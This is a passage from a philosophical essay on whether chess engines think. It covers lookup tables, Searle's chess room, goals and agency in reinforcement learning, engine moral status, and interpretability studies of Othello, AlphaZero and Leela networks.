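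| Up to 32 | 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ | about 2 × 10³¹ terabytes (estimate) |

The estimate for all eight-piece positions comes from de Man, who posts as syzygy, in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator* (2026). He has written a program that can generate the tables and has produced the first two, but he doesn't expect the full set before the end of 2030.

The full table for chess would fill nearly 10³⁰ hard drives of 24 terabytes each. At 0.7 kilograms a drive, they would weigh about 100,000 times as much as the Earth. Generating the table at the rate Guo generated the seven-piece tables would take about 5 × 10²⁹ years. The mathematician Daniel Gourion showed that there are fewer than 4 × 10³⁷ legal arrangements without promoted pieces, but even a table for that many positions could be about 10²³ times the size of the seven-piece set.

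In the 1952 broadcast, Max Newman said that he could write a routine in an hour or two to analyse chess completely, if nobody minded waiting "thousands of millions of years" for the result. Turing replied that all the real technical difficulty lay in the question of time.

### Does it matter that nobody can build it?

Block expected the objection that philosophers can ignore a machine that can't exist. His own machine is far less feasible than the chess table. He supposed that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings. He replied that his argument needs the machine to be only logically possible, because the view he was attacking is about what intelligence *is*. Similarly, we could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips are alive, even if we didn't have a better one.

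That reply works against defining thinking by behaviour, but not against using behaviour as evidence of thinking. Copeland argues that Turing never offered a definition and claimed at most that whatever passes his test does in fact think. A machine that could exist only in a very different universe doesn't refute that claim. When AlphaZero wins a game from the opening position, we can be sure it is not reading its moves from a complete table, so the imaginary table gives us no reason to discount the win. But if a program plays a seven-piece ending perfectly, we learn very little until we know whether it has the endgame tables.

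Block also tried to make his machine more realistic. Ordinary people misread sentences, get bored and change the subject, so a machine that only had to match them might manage with a small stock of replies and some tricks. He conceded that the tricks would only postpone the explosive growth in its size. Chess engines already combine memorised openings with other methods, and Kasparov exposed the limits of Deep Blue's memorised openings in 1996 by changing the order of moves in a well-known one.

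### Speed and compactness

Responding to Block at a conference in 1978, Daniel Dennett proposed amending the behavioural view so that a system counts as intelligent if it responds sensibly and avoids an exponential explosion of search, in which each extra step multiplies the work. Block answered that this gives up the behavioural view, since it sets a condition on what happens inside the system. He also asked whether the system must avoid the explosion altogether or only postpone it for long enough. Some version of his machine might qualify if postponing is enough, while people might fail if it isn't.

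Chess engines make this choice awkward. Even at its best, alpha-beta pruning only slows the growth in the number of positions to search, so Deep Blue postponed the explosion without avoiding it. Kasparov may have done the same by searching more selectively. The strict version of the amendment could therefore disqualify both players.

Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, argued that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence, because a creature that can't work out what is happening in time to act on it is not intelligent in practice. He imagined two machines running the same program, one a million times slower than the other, and was willing to call only the fast one a mind. He was responding to John Searle's argument that running a program is never enough for understanding, not to Block's machine. Requiring speed does little to rule out look-up tables, because a real endgame table produces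 a move faster than any grandmaster. Slowness is also less of a problem in chess, because nothing except the clock changes while a player thinks.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson sets out a better reply, based on compactness, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). A look-up table for conversation grows exponentially with the conversation's length, so it soon becomes too large to fit in the observable universe. If a program of manageable size gave the same replies, we would have to explain how it did so with so little storage. According to this reply, the explanation would have to include abstract concepts and abilities to learn and reason. Aaronson finds the idea extremely interesting but declines to endorse it, because it would mean that of two machines with the same behaviour, one has a mind because it is efficient.

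Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer that can choose a move in any legal position, usually a good one. Its 270 million numbers would take up about a gigabyte at four bytes each. The seven-piece tables take up about 17,000 times as much space and cover less than one in 10³⁰ of the legal positions. The comparison is not quite fair, because only the tables play perfectly. Still, the network can't have a separate entry for each position, so it must be using regularities that many positions share.

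Those regularities need not be concepts or reasons. The rule for winning at Nim takes a few lines, whereas a table of Nim positions grows without limit as the piles get larger. Yet a machine that applies the rule is no more a thinker than the table. Compactness is evidence of thought only where no short formula explains it. Nobody knows of such a formula for chess, so the reply has some force there.

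Block also imagined a computer that predicts your behaviour by calculating the motion of every particle in your body. It might avoid the explosion, since it solves the same equations over and over. He doubted that it would be thinking, but admitted that he had not fully argued for this part of his case. I would be less confident than he was if the machine were simulating Kasparov at the board, because every step in his reasoning would have a counterpart in the simulation.

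### Who did the thinking?

Perhaps the look-up machine seems thoughtless only because the thinking took place earlier. If Block's machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Someone could likewise credit the endgame tables' perfect play to the people who made them.

But nobody thought of the moves in an endgame table. Its programmers supplied the rules of chess and a method for working backwards, and many of the results surprised them. If anything thought about the individual positions, it was the program that generated the table. This is doubtful even on Newell and Simon's theory, because they described thinking as *selective* search, and the program works through every position without using rules of thumb about which ones matter.

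Block considered his machine unintelligent because of how little it does when it replies, not because of where its table came from. He pointed out that it would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident, with no programmers.

### Between looking up and working out

Stockfish can consult endgame tables during its search. A user in the forum thread *Tablebase suggestion* measured how much they help by running 50,000 fast games between a copy with the six-piece tables and a copy without them. The copy without them scored 49.82 per cent, a deficit of 1.26 Elo points with a margin of error of 1.46. Its search made up for nearly all of the disadvantage of not having the tables, although many of the games were probably decided before only six pieces remained.

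A change in the rules would show more clearly how these methods differ. Suppose stalemate, which is now a draw, became a win for the side that inflicts it. An endgame table would keep giving the old results until someone regenerated it. An engine that searches, once given the new rule, could apply it on the next move wherever its search reached a stalemate, though its evaluation function would still reflect the old game. Like the table, a network that plays without search would need to be updated, and it would keep choosing moves suited to the old rule until someone retrained it.

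The transformer's success with unfamiliar puzzles shows that it does more than retrieve stored answers. Networks can come to rely on stored answers, as AlphaGo's value network did before DeepMind trained it on more varied positions. But a network that does almost as well on new positions as on familiar ones has probably learned something general. That could still be a large stock of patterns that it applies in one step, or a procedure that takes the opponent's replies into account, and we may not be able to tell which from its moves alone.

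## Must a player understand, care or feel in order to think?

A machine that works out each move afresh is not a look-up table, but it might still lack something that thinking requires. Critics have variously said that a thinker must understand what its moves mean, care about the game, or be able to feel. Engines appear to do badly on all three, so it matters whether thinking requires any of them.

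### Searle's chess room

In 1996 John Searle compared Deep Blue to a pocket calculator. He gave a fuller argument in 1999 in "I Married a Computer", a review for The New York Review of Books of a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Searle wrote that Kasparov was consciously looking at a chessboard and trying to figure out his next move, while Deep Blue was shuffling symbols that its programmers used to represent pieces and moves. He argued that the machine had no way of knowing what the symbols represented, and that they could just as well have stood for "baseball plays or dance steps".

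Searle was adapting his Chinese room argument of 1980, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a program. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he concludes that computers manipulate strings of symbols by rule without understanding what they mean. The chess version runs as follows:

1. A man who does not know how to play chess sits locked in a room.
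2. People pass him symbols. Unknown to him, they represent positions on a chessboard.
3. He looks up in a rule book what to do and passes other symbols back.
4. If the book is good enough he wins, and the people outside say that he understands chess.
5. They are wrong, because he understands nothing of chess.
6. If running the program does not give him an understanding of chess, it does not give a computer one either.

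Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that he had never cited Deep Blue as evidence of superior intelligence, but the argument doesn't depend on whether he had.

Turing was nearly in the man's position when he played his paper machine's moves against Alick Glennie, except that he understood chess.

The usual reply to Searle is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the book and his notes. Nobody expects a single neuron in Kasparov's brain to understand chess, so the man's ignorance doesn't show that the whole system is ignorant. The man is also poorly placed to observe what the system is doing. Deep Blue could examine 36 billion positions in a three-minute move. At one minute per position, the man would take about 68,000 years to choose a single move.

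In 1980 Searle answered the objection that the whole system understands even if the man doesn't. He argued that if the man memorised the book and did all the work in his head, the whole system would be inside him and he still wouldn't understand. In the chess version, he would beat strong players without knowing that he had played anyone. Defenders of the system reply that his brain would then support two sets of abilities that do not share information, and that when he says he can't play chess he speaks for only one of them. This is coherent, but it shows only that the system could understand chess, and we would need further reason to think that it does.

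### What is there to understand about a bishop?

Searle's argument is less convincing for chess than for Chinese. The Chinese word for rice refers to something people eat, and a person could follow rules for using the symbol without ever finding that out. A chess bishop is whatever piece starts on certain squares and moves and captures diagonally, and it does not refer to anything.

In 1985, the philosopher John Haugeland called chess a *formal* game, meaning that it is self-contained and that it doesn't matter what the pieces are made of. Chess played with helicopters on rooftops would still be chess. Its rules are also *constitutive*, meaning that they make the activity possible. Nobody could castle without the rules of chess, whereas people could drive without traffic rules. Gustafsson (2014), writing about Ludwig Wittgenstein's comparisons between chess and language, treats this point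 about rules as a commonplace.

If the rules make the pieces what they are, Deep Blue's symbols could not so easily have stood for dance steps. The dance would need a step for every chess move, permitted in exactly the same circumstances, and a final pose for checkmate. The dancers would then be playing chess. Baseball has no such structure, so reading the symbols as baseball plays would not make sense of what the machine did with them. People sometimes play chess by exchanging only symbols, as in games by post, and we don't doubt that they understand it.

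A machine could therefore understand a good deal about a position, such as which pieces are in danger and why a plan fails. How much a particular engine understands depends on how it works. We can't use Searle's argument to settle this, because he means it to apply to every program, however good or bad.

Searle has another argument, though. He calls a feature of the world *observer-relative* if it exists only because people treat certain things in certain ways. Money is observer-relative, whereas mass exists whatever anyone thinks about it. He accepts that a chess machine is more intelligent than Kasparov in an observer-relative sense, since we can use it to get better results, but says that in itself it is just an electronic circuit.

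Searle's own list of things that depend on observers includes football games, so chess must belong there too. When Kasparov pushes a piece of wood across a board, it counts as a chess move only because people have agreed on a game. The same is true of Deep Blue's moves. The difference, if there is one, is that Kasparov is one of the people whose agreement sustains the game.

### A tribe without games

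In section 200 of his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein imagined something like the chess dance. Two people from a tribe that has no games sit at a chessboard and go through the moves of a game, with all the thoughts that usually go with them. Wittgenstein wrote that if we saw this, we would say they were playing chess. But suppose they yell and stamp their feet instead, in a way that the right rules could translate into a game of chess. He asked whether we would still want to say they were playing a game, and what right we would have to say so.

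He left the question open, but he had just described playing chess as a custom, like giving an order or making a report. If it is a custom, matching the structure of chess is not enough, and the dancers may not be playing chess.

This helps Searle less than it might seem. Giving the stampers a richer conscious life would not obviously turn their stamping into chess. They lack a community that plays games. Deep Blue had one, since it faced an opponent in an organised match and everyone involved treated its moves as chess moves. But the chess clock was part of the same match and nobody thinks it was playing, so we still need a way to tell a player from a piece of equipment.

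### "Computers don't give a damn"

Haugeland thought the difference was commitment. The trouble with artificial intelligence, he wrote in 1979, is that "computers don't give a damn". In later essays he used chess to explain what he thought they lacked. A player has to recognise what is on the board, such as a rook or an attack on two pieces at once. She also has to recognise whether the rules allow what is happening, and insist that the game keeps to them.

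Suppose a player comes back from a break and finds her knight on a square it could not have reached. Instead of playing on, she looks for an explanation, perhaps that somebody's sleeve caught the knight, and puts it back. If pieces kept moving by themselves and nothing could stop them, she would eventually give up the game. *Rule-governed Practices in the Natural World*, which draws on Haugeland, argues that genuinely following a rule requires this kind of resilience, and adds that rules have a social side.

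*Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* objects that Haugeland does not treat the two kinds of recognition equally, and so makes our relation to the world look too much like a convention. That would be a serious fault in an account of physics, but it matters less for chess because chess is a convention.

Engines do not hold themselves to the rules in Haugeland's sense. A typical engine generates only legal moves, so it never has an illegal move of its own to reject. If someone sets up the board with a knight on the wrong square, the engine evaluates that position like any other. Many chess programs reject an opponent's illegal moves, but if a programmer deleted the code that does this, nothing else in the program would restore it.

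Haugeland also holds that a player must try to win. This is more plausible as a condition for playing chess than for thinking about it. A player bribed to lose must find moves that lose without arousing suspicion, which may take more thought than winning. Haugeland could fairly say that this person is only pretending to play, but they are certainly thinking. They also want the money, so it may still be true that a thinker must want something, even if not to win.

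### The queen that came out early

Daniel Dennett thought that a system needs little in order to want something. His *intentional stance* is the strategy of predicting a system's behavior by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and will act rationally on them. The chess computer was one of his standard examples. If you attack a strong engine's queen with a pawn, you can expect it to move the queen, take the pawn or do something even better, without knowing anything about its circuits. You can also predict that it will beat you, even if you can't predict any of its moves.

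Dennett once heard a programmer criticise a rival's chess program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." This was useful to know, because opponents could count on chasing the queen around the board. But nothing in the program meant "I should get my queen out early". Cummins (1986) quotes the story in *Inexplicit Information*, asks what could make the remark true, and describes several ways a program might come to behave like this.

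| Why the queen comes out early | What the program contains |
|---|---|
| During the game, it sets itself the goal of deploying its highest-rated piece, which is the queen | An explicit goal |
| It considers the least valuable pieces first, but a scoring rule designed for later in the game rejects most of their early moves | A decision that only a queen move will do, but no goal of deploying the queen early |
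| Good opponents exploit its weak tactics until only the queen can protect its knights | Nothing about deploying the queen; drawing it out is the opponent's goal |
| It carries out the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen" | An instruction that it follows but does not represent |

The programmer who wrote the instruction in the last row presumably believed it, but Cummins denies that the program does. A rubber band behaves according to the rule "if pulled, stretch", but it has no beliefs about stretching. Cummins thinks a system believes something only if it represents it, can use it as a premise in reasoning, and can revise it in light of evidence. By this standard the program has no belief about when to deploy the queen. Cummins does say that the program represents where the pieces are, and that these representations play something like the role of beliefs, though Searle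 would deny even this.

Dennett's defenders can reply with his 1991 argument that intentional descriptions are more than convenient fictions because they pick out real patterns, which anyone who looked only at the circuits would miss. Dung takes a similar view of goals in *Understanding Artificial Agency*. A system has goals in a minimal sense if it seeks out certain states in many different situations and returns to them when something interferes. A chess engine does this, and Dung sees that as an objective fact about its behaviour. A table does not, and neither does a pocket calculator, whose behaviour is no easier to predict if we say that it wants to get its sums right.

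Testing can settle some of this dispute. If the queen comes out early only because good opponents force it out, it should stay at home against weak ones. In that case, the program did not think it should bring the queen out early. But a program that sets itself the goal and one that merely follows the instruction might behave alike in every game. Cummins would still see a difference between them, which matters if thinking involves reasoning from what one believes.

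### Goals that come from reward

On the intentional stance, it does not matter how a system came to have its goals. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, thinks that this history determines whether the system has goals at all. He distinguishes goals from functions. A heart can pump well or badly, so it has a function, but it does not pursue anything. An agent does pursue things, and Butlin argues that a system becomes an agent by learning to produce its outputs for the sake of their later effects.

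He contrasts two ways of training a machine. In *supervised learning*, the machine produces an answer and training corrects it towards the right one. A network that labels photographs learns this way, and its label for one photograph doesn't affect which photograph comes next. In *reinforcement learning*, nobody gives the machine the right answer. Each action affects the situation it faces next, and it receives a number called a reward. To do well, it must learn to take actions that bring no immediate reward when they make a larger one possible later.

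One common method gives each action *a* in each situation *s* an estimated value, *Q*(*s*, *a*). After each action, training moves the estimate in the direction of the error

*R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*),

where *R* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the next situation, *a*′ is the best action there, and γ says how much later rewards count. Suppose a win is worth 1 and everything else 0, γ is 1, all the estimates start at 0, and each correction removes half the error. The first time the machine gives checkmate, the error for that move is 1, so its estimate rises to 0.5. The next time it plays the quiet move that made the checkmate possible, it receives no reward, but the best action in the new situation now has a value of 0.5. The quiet move's estimate therefore rises to 0.25. Over many games, the credit for winning passes back to earlier and earlier moves.

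Butlin's account may imply, surprisingly, that Stockfish, the strongest chess engine in the world, is not an agent, while the weaker AlphaZero is. Deep Blue planned ahead, but its designers supplied the rules and nearly all of its evaluation function, and Butlin says that planning with a model someone else provided is not enough for agency. Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer to predict Stockfish's estimates, and Butlin holds that a system trained by supervised learning to mimic an agent is not itself an agent, even if it behaves the same way. AlphaZero seems to qualify, because it learned from the results of its own games. Today's Stockfish probably does not, because its network learned from data that the Leela Chess Zero project supplied, not from its own play.

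Butlin also accepts that a trained network that can no longer learn is still an agent, because learning explains what it does, but that a perfect copy that came into existence by chance would not be one. Many people will find this hard to believe, since the two would choose the same moves by the same steps. If thinking consists in what happens while a player chooses a move, their different histories can't make only one of them a thinker. Butlin's account is more convincing as an explanation of where a machine's goals come from than as a test for thought.

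Butlin goes further in a later paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), arguing that systems that learn from reward and also search ahead with a model can do something we can reasonably call acting for reasons. AlphaZero does both. Dung thinks this standard is too low. He suggests that a system acts for reasons in the full sense if it has beliefs and can also reflect on its reasons and approve or reject them. AlphaZero can discard a move when its search finds a good reply for the opponent, but it cannot consider whether that was a good reason to discard it. Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, complains that writers on the subject simply assume that artificial systems are agents.

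None of this amounts to caring about winning. Butlin says he is not describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. Training made AlphaZero pursue wins, and we can judge its moves by whether they help it win, but AlphaZero does not judge itself by any standard it could also decide to abandon.

### Jefferson's demand

In a 1949 lecture, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that a machine would equal a brain only when it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt, and "not only write it but know that it had written it". No mechanism, he said, could feel "pleasure at its successes, grief when its valves fuse". To meet his standard, a chess engine would have to know that it had won and be glad about it.

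Turing answered Jefferson the following year. He wrote that if the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be that machine, then the only way to be sure another person thinks is to be that person. Everyone could then believe that they alone think. Instead of arguing about this, people adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks". Turing expected Jefferson to accept questioning the machine as a test. He imagined asking a sonnet writer why the poem compares someone to a summer's day when "a winter's day" would scan equally well, and being told that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. He did not think Jefferson would still call a machine an "easy contrivance" if it could keep up answers like that.

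Turing's reply works well against someone who demands certainty, but less well against someone who only wants evidence. We have evidence that other people have feelings, because their brains are like ours and they cry out at the things that hurt us. An engine resembles us in neither way. The reply also doesn't support the claim that an engine built only to play chess thinks, because such an engine can't answer questions about its moves.

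Copeland reads Turing as treating thinking and feeling as separate questions. In his introduction to Turing's chess essay, he argues that even if no machine could feel, this would be beside the point, because Turing was proposing a test for thought. Copeland also points out that Turing thought a computer could replace any machine in a very wide class, but not a bulldozer, a steam engine or a telescope. A computer can calculate what a bulldozer would do, but it cannot move earth. According to Copeland, Turing presumably left it open whether a machine that feels is also something a computer could simulate but not replace.

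Searle wrote in The New York Review of Books that a computer simulation of the brain processes that cause consciousness will not be conscious, just as a simulation of digestion will not digest a pizza. This is plausible if feeling depends on the biology of the brain, or on something with the same causal powers. It is much less plausible for thinking in general, because simulating some things produces the real thing. If a computer simulates two people playing chess, the result is a game of chess that anyone can write down and study. The pizza example counts against thinking machines only if working out a move is more like digesting than like playing, which Searle assumes without showing it.

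Evidence from human players gives some support to Copeland's separation. De Groot's masters had good ideas they could not trace to any conscious reasoning, and Searle himself supposes that Kasparov had "all sorts of unconscious thoughts" about the game. So thinking can go on without being felt. But these players were all conscious, so their unconscious thoughts do not show that something that never feels anything could think.

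Turing also suspected that machines might develop emotions without anyone designing them to. In the 1952 broadcast, he said that emotions were "likely to occur as a sort of by-product of genuine teaching", as the philosopher Diane Proudfoot recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. He was talking about machines that would learn from a teacher and from experience, as a child does. AlphaZero's training was much narrower. In this field, a "reward" is a number that training uses to adjust other numbers, and nothing about the procedure gives us a reason to think that AlphaZero enjoyed winning.

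### Can losing be bad for an engine?

Even if thinking does not require feeling, feeling may matter for how we ought to treat a machine. A being has *moral status* if it matters morally for its own sake. Someone who breaks a chess clock may wrong its owner, but not the clock. On the dominant view, as Dung describes it, moral status depends on *sentience*, the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experiences. If that is right, an engine's skill at chess gives us no reason to think that losing is bad for it. Such skill is not even a rough guide to sentience, since a mouse can't play chess but can very probably suffer.

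Other accounts don't require experience. On a desire theory of welfare, a being's life goes well when it gets what it wants, whether or not it feels satisfied. Dung lists several philosophers, including Shelly Kagan, Jonathan Birch and François Kammerer, who have expressed sympathy for the idea that some form of agency could be enough for moral status, even without consciousness. On such a view, losing might be bad for AlphaZero simply because it was trying to win.

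It is hard to say what kind of wanting counts. Dung does not commit himself to any of these accounts, but he argues that minimal goals are not enough, because a being can have them without its interests mattering to it. Bacteria have minimal goals, since they avoid harmful substances. If such goals were enough, washing our hands would be a moral disaster, and so would testing two copies of Stockfish against each other over 50,000 games.

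Long-term plans might make a moral difference, since on some accounts death is bad for people partly because it frustrates their plans for the future. A chess engine's goal doesn't extend beyond the current game, so switching it off between games wouldn't frustrate anything, even if we took its goal seriously. Dung adds that pursuing more distant goals doesn't by itself make a being's interests matter morally.

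It is also hard to say who loses. AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself, and in every decisive game the same network was both winner and loser. If losing was bad for it, winning was presumably good for it at the same moment. During a match after training, the network does not change, whatever the result. A desire theorist can reply that a desire may be frustrated without its holder finding out, as when someone's life's work fails after their death, but that person had a view of what they wanted and why it mattered.

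Birch proposes that a being's interests might begin to matter morally when it can reflect on them and endorse them, because it then adopts an attitude of care towards them. A machine would not necessarily have to be conscious to meet this test, but it would have to be able to consider whether winning at chess was worth pursuing. A program built only to play chess can compare moves, but it has no way to compare winning with anything else.

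## Do game-playing networks form plans and concepts?

When a network plays without searching, its moves alone can't show whether it looked ahead or only recognised a pattern. Researchers have therefore begun to examine and alter the computations inside such networks.

### Reading a network and changing it

A network processes a position in layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones, called *activations*, and passes them to the next layer. A *probe* is a small program that researchers train to predict a feature of the position from the activations, such as whether White has a knight that no pawn can drive away. If the probe also does well on new positions, the activations carry information about that feature.

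A powerful probe might compute the feature from whatever numbers it receives. To check this, researchers train the same kind of probe on an untrained network, whose numbers are random, and compare the results. But even a probe that passes this check shows only that the information is in the network, which may never use it. For example, a probe could probably find the colour of the king's square, which rarely has much to do with the best move.

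An *intervention* tests whether the network uses the information. Researchers change the activations that seem to represent a feature, without changing the position, and let the network finish its calculation. If it then chooses the move that would suit a position where the feature was different, it was relying on those activations. This is stronger evidence than a probe for the same reason that a drug trial is stronger evidence than a survey of people who happen to take the drug. Researchers still need a comparison, because a large enough change almost anywhere in a network will spoil its play.

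### The Othello network

The clearest case so far comes from Othello, a simpler game than chess. Players place discs on a board of 64 squares and turn over any enemy discs trapped in a line between two of their own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 20 million games made up of random legal moves. The network received each game as a list of moves, with a different symbol for each of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc. Its only task was to predict a legal next move, and it was not given the rules or a description of the board.

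On new games, the network's first choice of move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained copy. To test whether it had memorised games, the researchers picked one of the four possible first moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains the next step with a story about a crow that listens to your Othello games and starts calling out moves, nearly all of them legal. You then find that it has laid out two kinds of seed in a grid that matches your board. Li and colleagues used a probe to look for a similar representation of the board inside the network. At the best layer, the probe got 1.7 per cent of the squares wrong, compared with about 26 per cent on an untrained network.

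They needed a fairly complicated probe to do this. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a much simpler one works if it labels discs "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. It classified 99.6 per cent of squares correctly. They could then change how the network represented a disc's colour by adding a fixed list of numbers to its activations. In 1,000 test cases, they compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 2.72 errors on average without the intervention and 0.10 with it.

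Li and colleagues had already shown that such changes work even when no legal game could lead to the altered board. The network could not have memorized those answers from earlier games, so it must have been working out legal moves from something that functions as a board.

However, the network doesn't always work out the whole board before the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, towards the end of a game, it often settles on the right legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board becomes readable. With few empty squares left, a shortcut may be enough to find them. The network also learned from random games, so it didn't learn which moves are good. It shows that a network can build a model of its situation from very limited evidence, but this falls short of planning.

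### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess from the rules and its own games, so it could not have copied concepts from human players. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked for human concepts in the network anyway. They used concepts that programmers had already turned into formulas for older engines, such as passed pawns (pawns that no enemy pawn can stop), piece mobility and king safety. They trained simple probes for each concept at every layer and at many stages of AlphaZero's training.

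The probes predicted many of the concepts better from the network's activations than from the raw position, so the network was computing something related to these concepts, and the probes weren't computing them entirely by themselves. Early in training, the number of pieces on each side largely explained how AlphaZero evaluated positions. King safety and mobility became important much later. A second training run followed nearly the same course.

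Human beginners follow a similar order, counting pieces before they worry about the king. But McGrath and colleagues found that AlphaZero's development did not repeat the history of human chess, and that the probes tended to reconstruct human concepts incompletely. They also acknowledged that their method could show only correlation. Many concepts appeared at about the time AlphaZero's choice of moves was changing fastest, which suggests that the concepts influenced its play, but the two changes might have had a common cause.

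A chess network may also use human concepts at one stage of its calculation and then drop them. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined a chess transformer of grandmaster strength. Concepts such as control of the centre could be detected with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50 to 65 per cent accuracy in deeper ones. The paper describes the deeper layers as drifting towards "alien representations". That may be right, but a simpler possible explanation is that the network no longer needs to keep track of control of the centre once it has used it to choose a move.

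### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

If AlphaZero has concepts of its own, probes for human concepts will miss them. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) therefore started from AlphaZero's choices. They compared the activations along a line of play that its search preferred with those along a line it rejected, and treated any direction in the activations that consistently separated the two as a candidate concept.

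Most of the candidate concepts could have been artifacts of the calculation, so the researchers filtered them. A concept had to be teachable, meaning that a weaker version of AlphaZero improved after training on positions that illustrated it. It also had to be new, meaning that activations from AlphaZero's own games accounted for it better than activations from human games did.

Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the surviving concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions to some of these positions, then tried new ones. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set. They were given only examples, with no verbal definition of any concept, so they had to work out what the examples had in common.

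The result is hard to explain if AlphaZero's strength consists only of unrelated facts, because facts about one position would not help a grandmaster with another. But four people is a small group, and players may improve simply by getting used to a type of puzzle. A comparison group that studied ordinary puzzles for as long would show how much the concepts had helped. Bhaskar and colleagues have tried to access such knowledge more directly by connecting a language model to Leela's network so that the language model can explain moves in words.

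### Does Leela's network look ahead?

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied a Leela network with its search switched off. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one did not, because these were the most likely to need calculation.

In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on g6. A pawn must take it, and White then moves a rook to h4, giving checkmate. A network that looks ahead should have some record of the rook's move before it plays the knight's. Leela's network keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers expected the activations at h4 to be important.

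To test this, they made a small change to the position, such as moving one piece, so that the sacrifice no longer worked. They chose changes that a weaker network barely reacted to. Then they ran the network on the original position but replaced the activations for a single square with those from the altered position. If h4 were just another empty square to the network, replacing its activations should have made little difference.

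Replacing the tenth-layer activations at the destination of the player's second move had a large effect, lowering the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. Log odds are the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability, so a move that started at 50 per cent would fall to 13 per cent. Excluding the first move's destination and the square where the position had been altered, replacing the activations at the most influential other square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would take 50 per cent down to 37.

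The researchers also found one way this information reaches the first move. Transformers contain *attention heads*, which carry information from one square to another, and one head often carried this information from the second destination back to the first, from h4 to g6 in the example. Setting that one connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had much less effect.

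Other heads track how particular pieces move. When the researchers stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of h4, the network could no longer register what a rook there would attack. Blocking the matching heads in this way cut the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the longer puzzles. A probe predicted the player's move after next with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent on an untrained network.

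These puzzles were an unusual selection. In 83 per cent of them the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, and the effects were weaker in the rest. Jenner and colleagues also tested only one line of play at a time, which can show that the network looks ahead but not that it compares several lines, as a player has to when choosing a move.

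In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found traces of moves up to the seventh half-move, which is the player's fourth move, though the probe was not very accurate at that distance. He also collected 609 puzzles with two roughly equal solutions. When he disturbed the square for the second move of one solution, the network often became more likely to begin the other, as we would expect if it weighs the two lines against each other. Different heads were involved when the line ended in checkmate, so the network seems to have several specialised procedures rather than one for all positions.

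### Is looking ahead the same as planning?

Cruz says he cannot definitively tell "true planning" from sophisticated pattern matching. This is difficult partly because the two overlap. The network may have learned a pattern such as "sacrifice here, rook there", which contains a future move. But if a pattern represents the network's next move after its opponent replies, and changes the network's present move when that later move stops working, it already functions partly as a plan.

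Deliberate reasoning requires intermediate steps that affect the move. The interventions show that Leela's network takes such steps in many difficult puzzles, without a search program and in a single pass through its layers.

Chess players usually use "plan" to mean more than a calculated sequence of moves. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, distinguishes calculation of concrete continuations from strategic planning, which organises a series of moves around a longer-term goal. A player might decide to exchange bishops, bring the king to the centre and then win a weak pawn, without yet knowing when each step will happen. The experiments on Leela concern short forcing lines with one right answer, so they provide good evidence of calculation but little evidence about whether Leela plans strategically.

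### Finding the answer and playing something else

Even calculation does not always decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* takes the part of Leela's network that normally produces the final move and applies it to each earlier layer, which shows what the network would play if it stopped there. In one mate-in-two puzzle, the preferred move changed from a queen move to a greedy capture, then a check, then a quiet rook move, and became the correct knight sacrifice only at the end.

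In other puzzles, the network ranked the right move first in an earlier layer but ended up choosing a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek collected 8,648 difficult puzzles of this kind. The network still seemed to look ahead normally in them. A probe could find the player's move after next with up to 79 per cent accuracy, and cutting the connection that Jenner and colleagues had identified still made the right move less likely. In 97 per cent of these puzzles, the network estimated better winning chances after the right move than after the move it chose.

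The solution was usually a sacrifice, but the network usually played a quieter move. The researchers suspected that the last layers contained a general preference for safety, which is sensible in most games. They shifted the activations against that preference and recovered 71.7 per cent of the lost solutions. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same change solved 519 more but failed 129 it had previously solved, so caution was sometimes correct.

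A human player can also calculate a sacrifice correctly, distrust it and play a safer move. We would say that this player thought of the winning move but didn't act on it. The comparison is imperfect because the player could tell us about the doubt. But it still shows that a network may have worked out the solution even if it played the wrong move.

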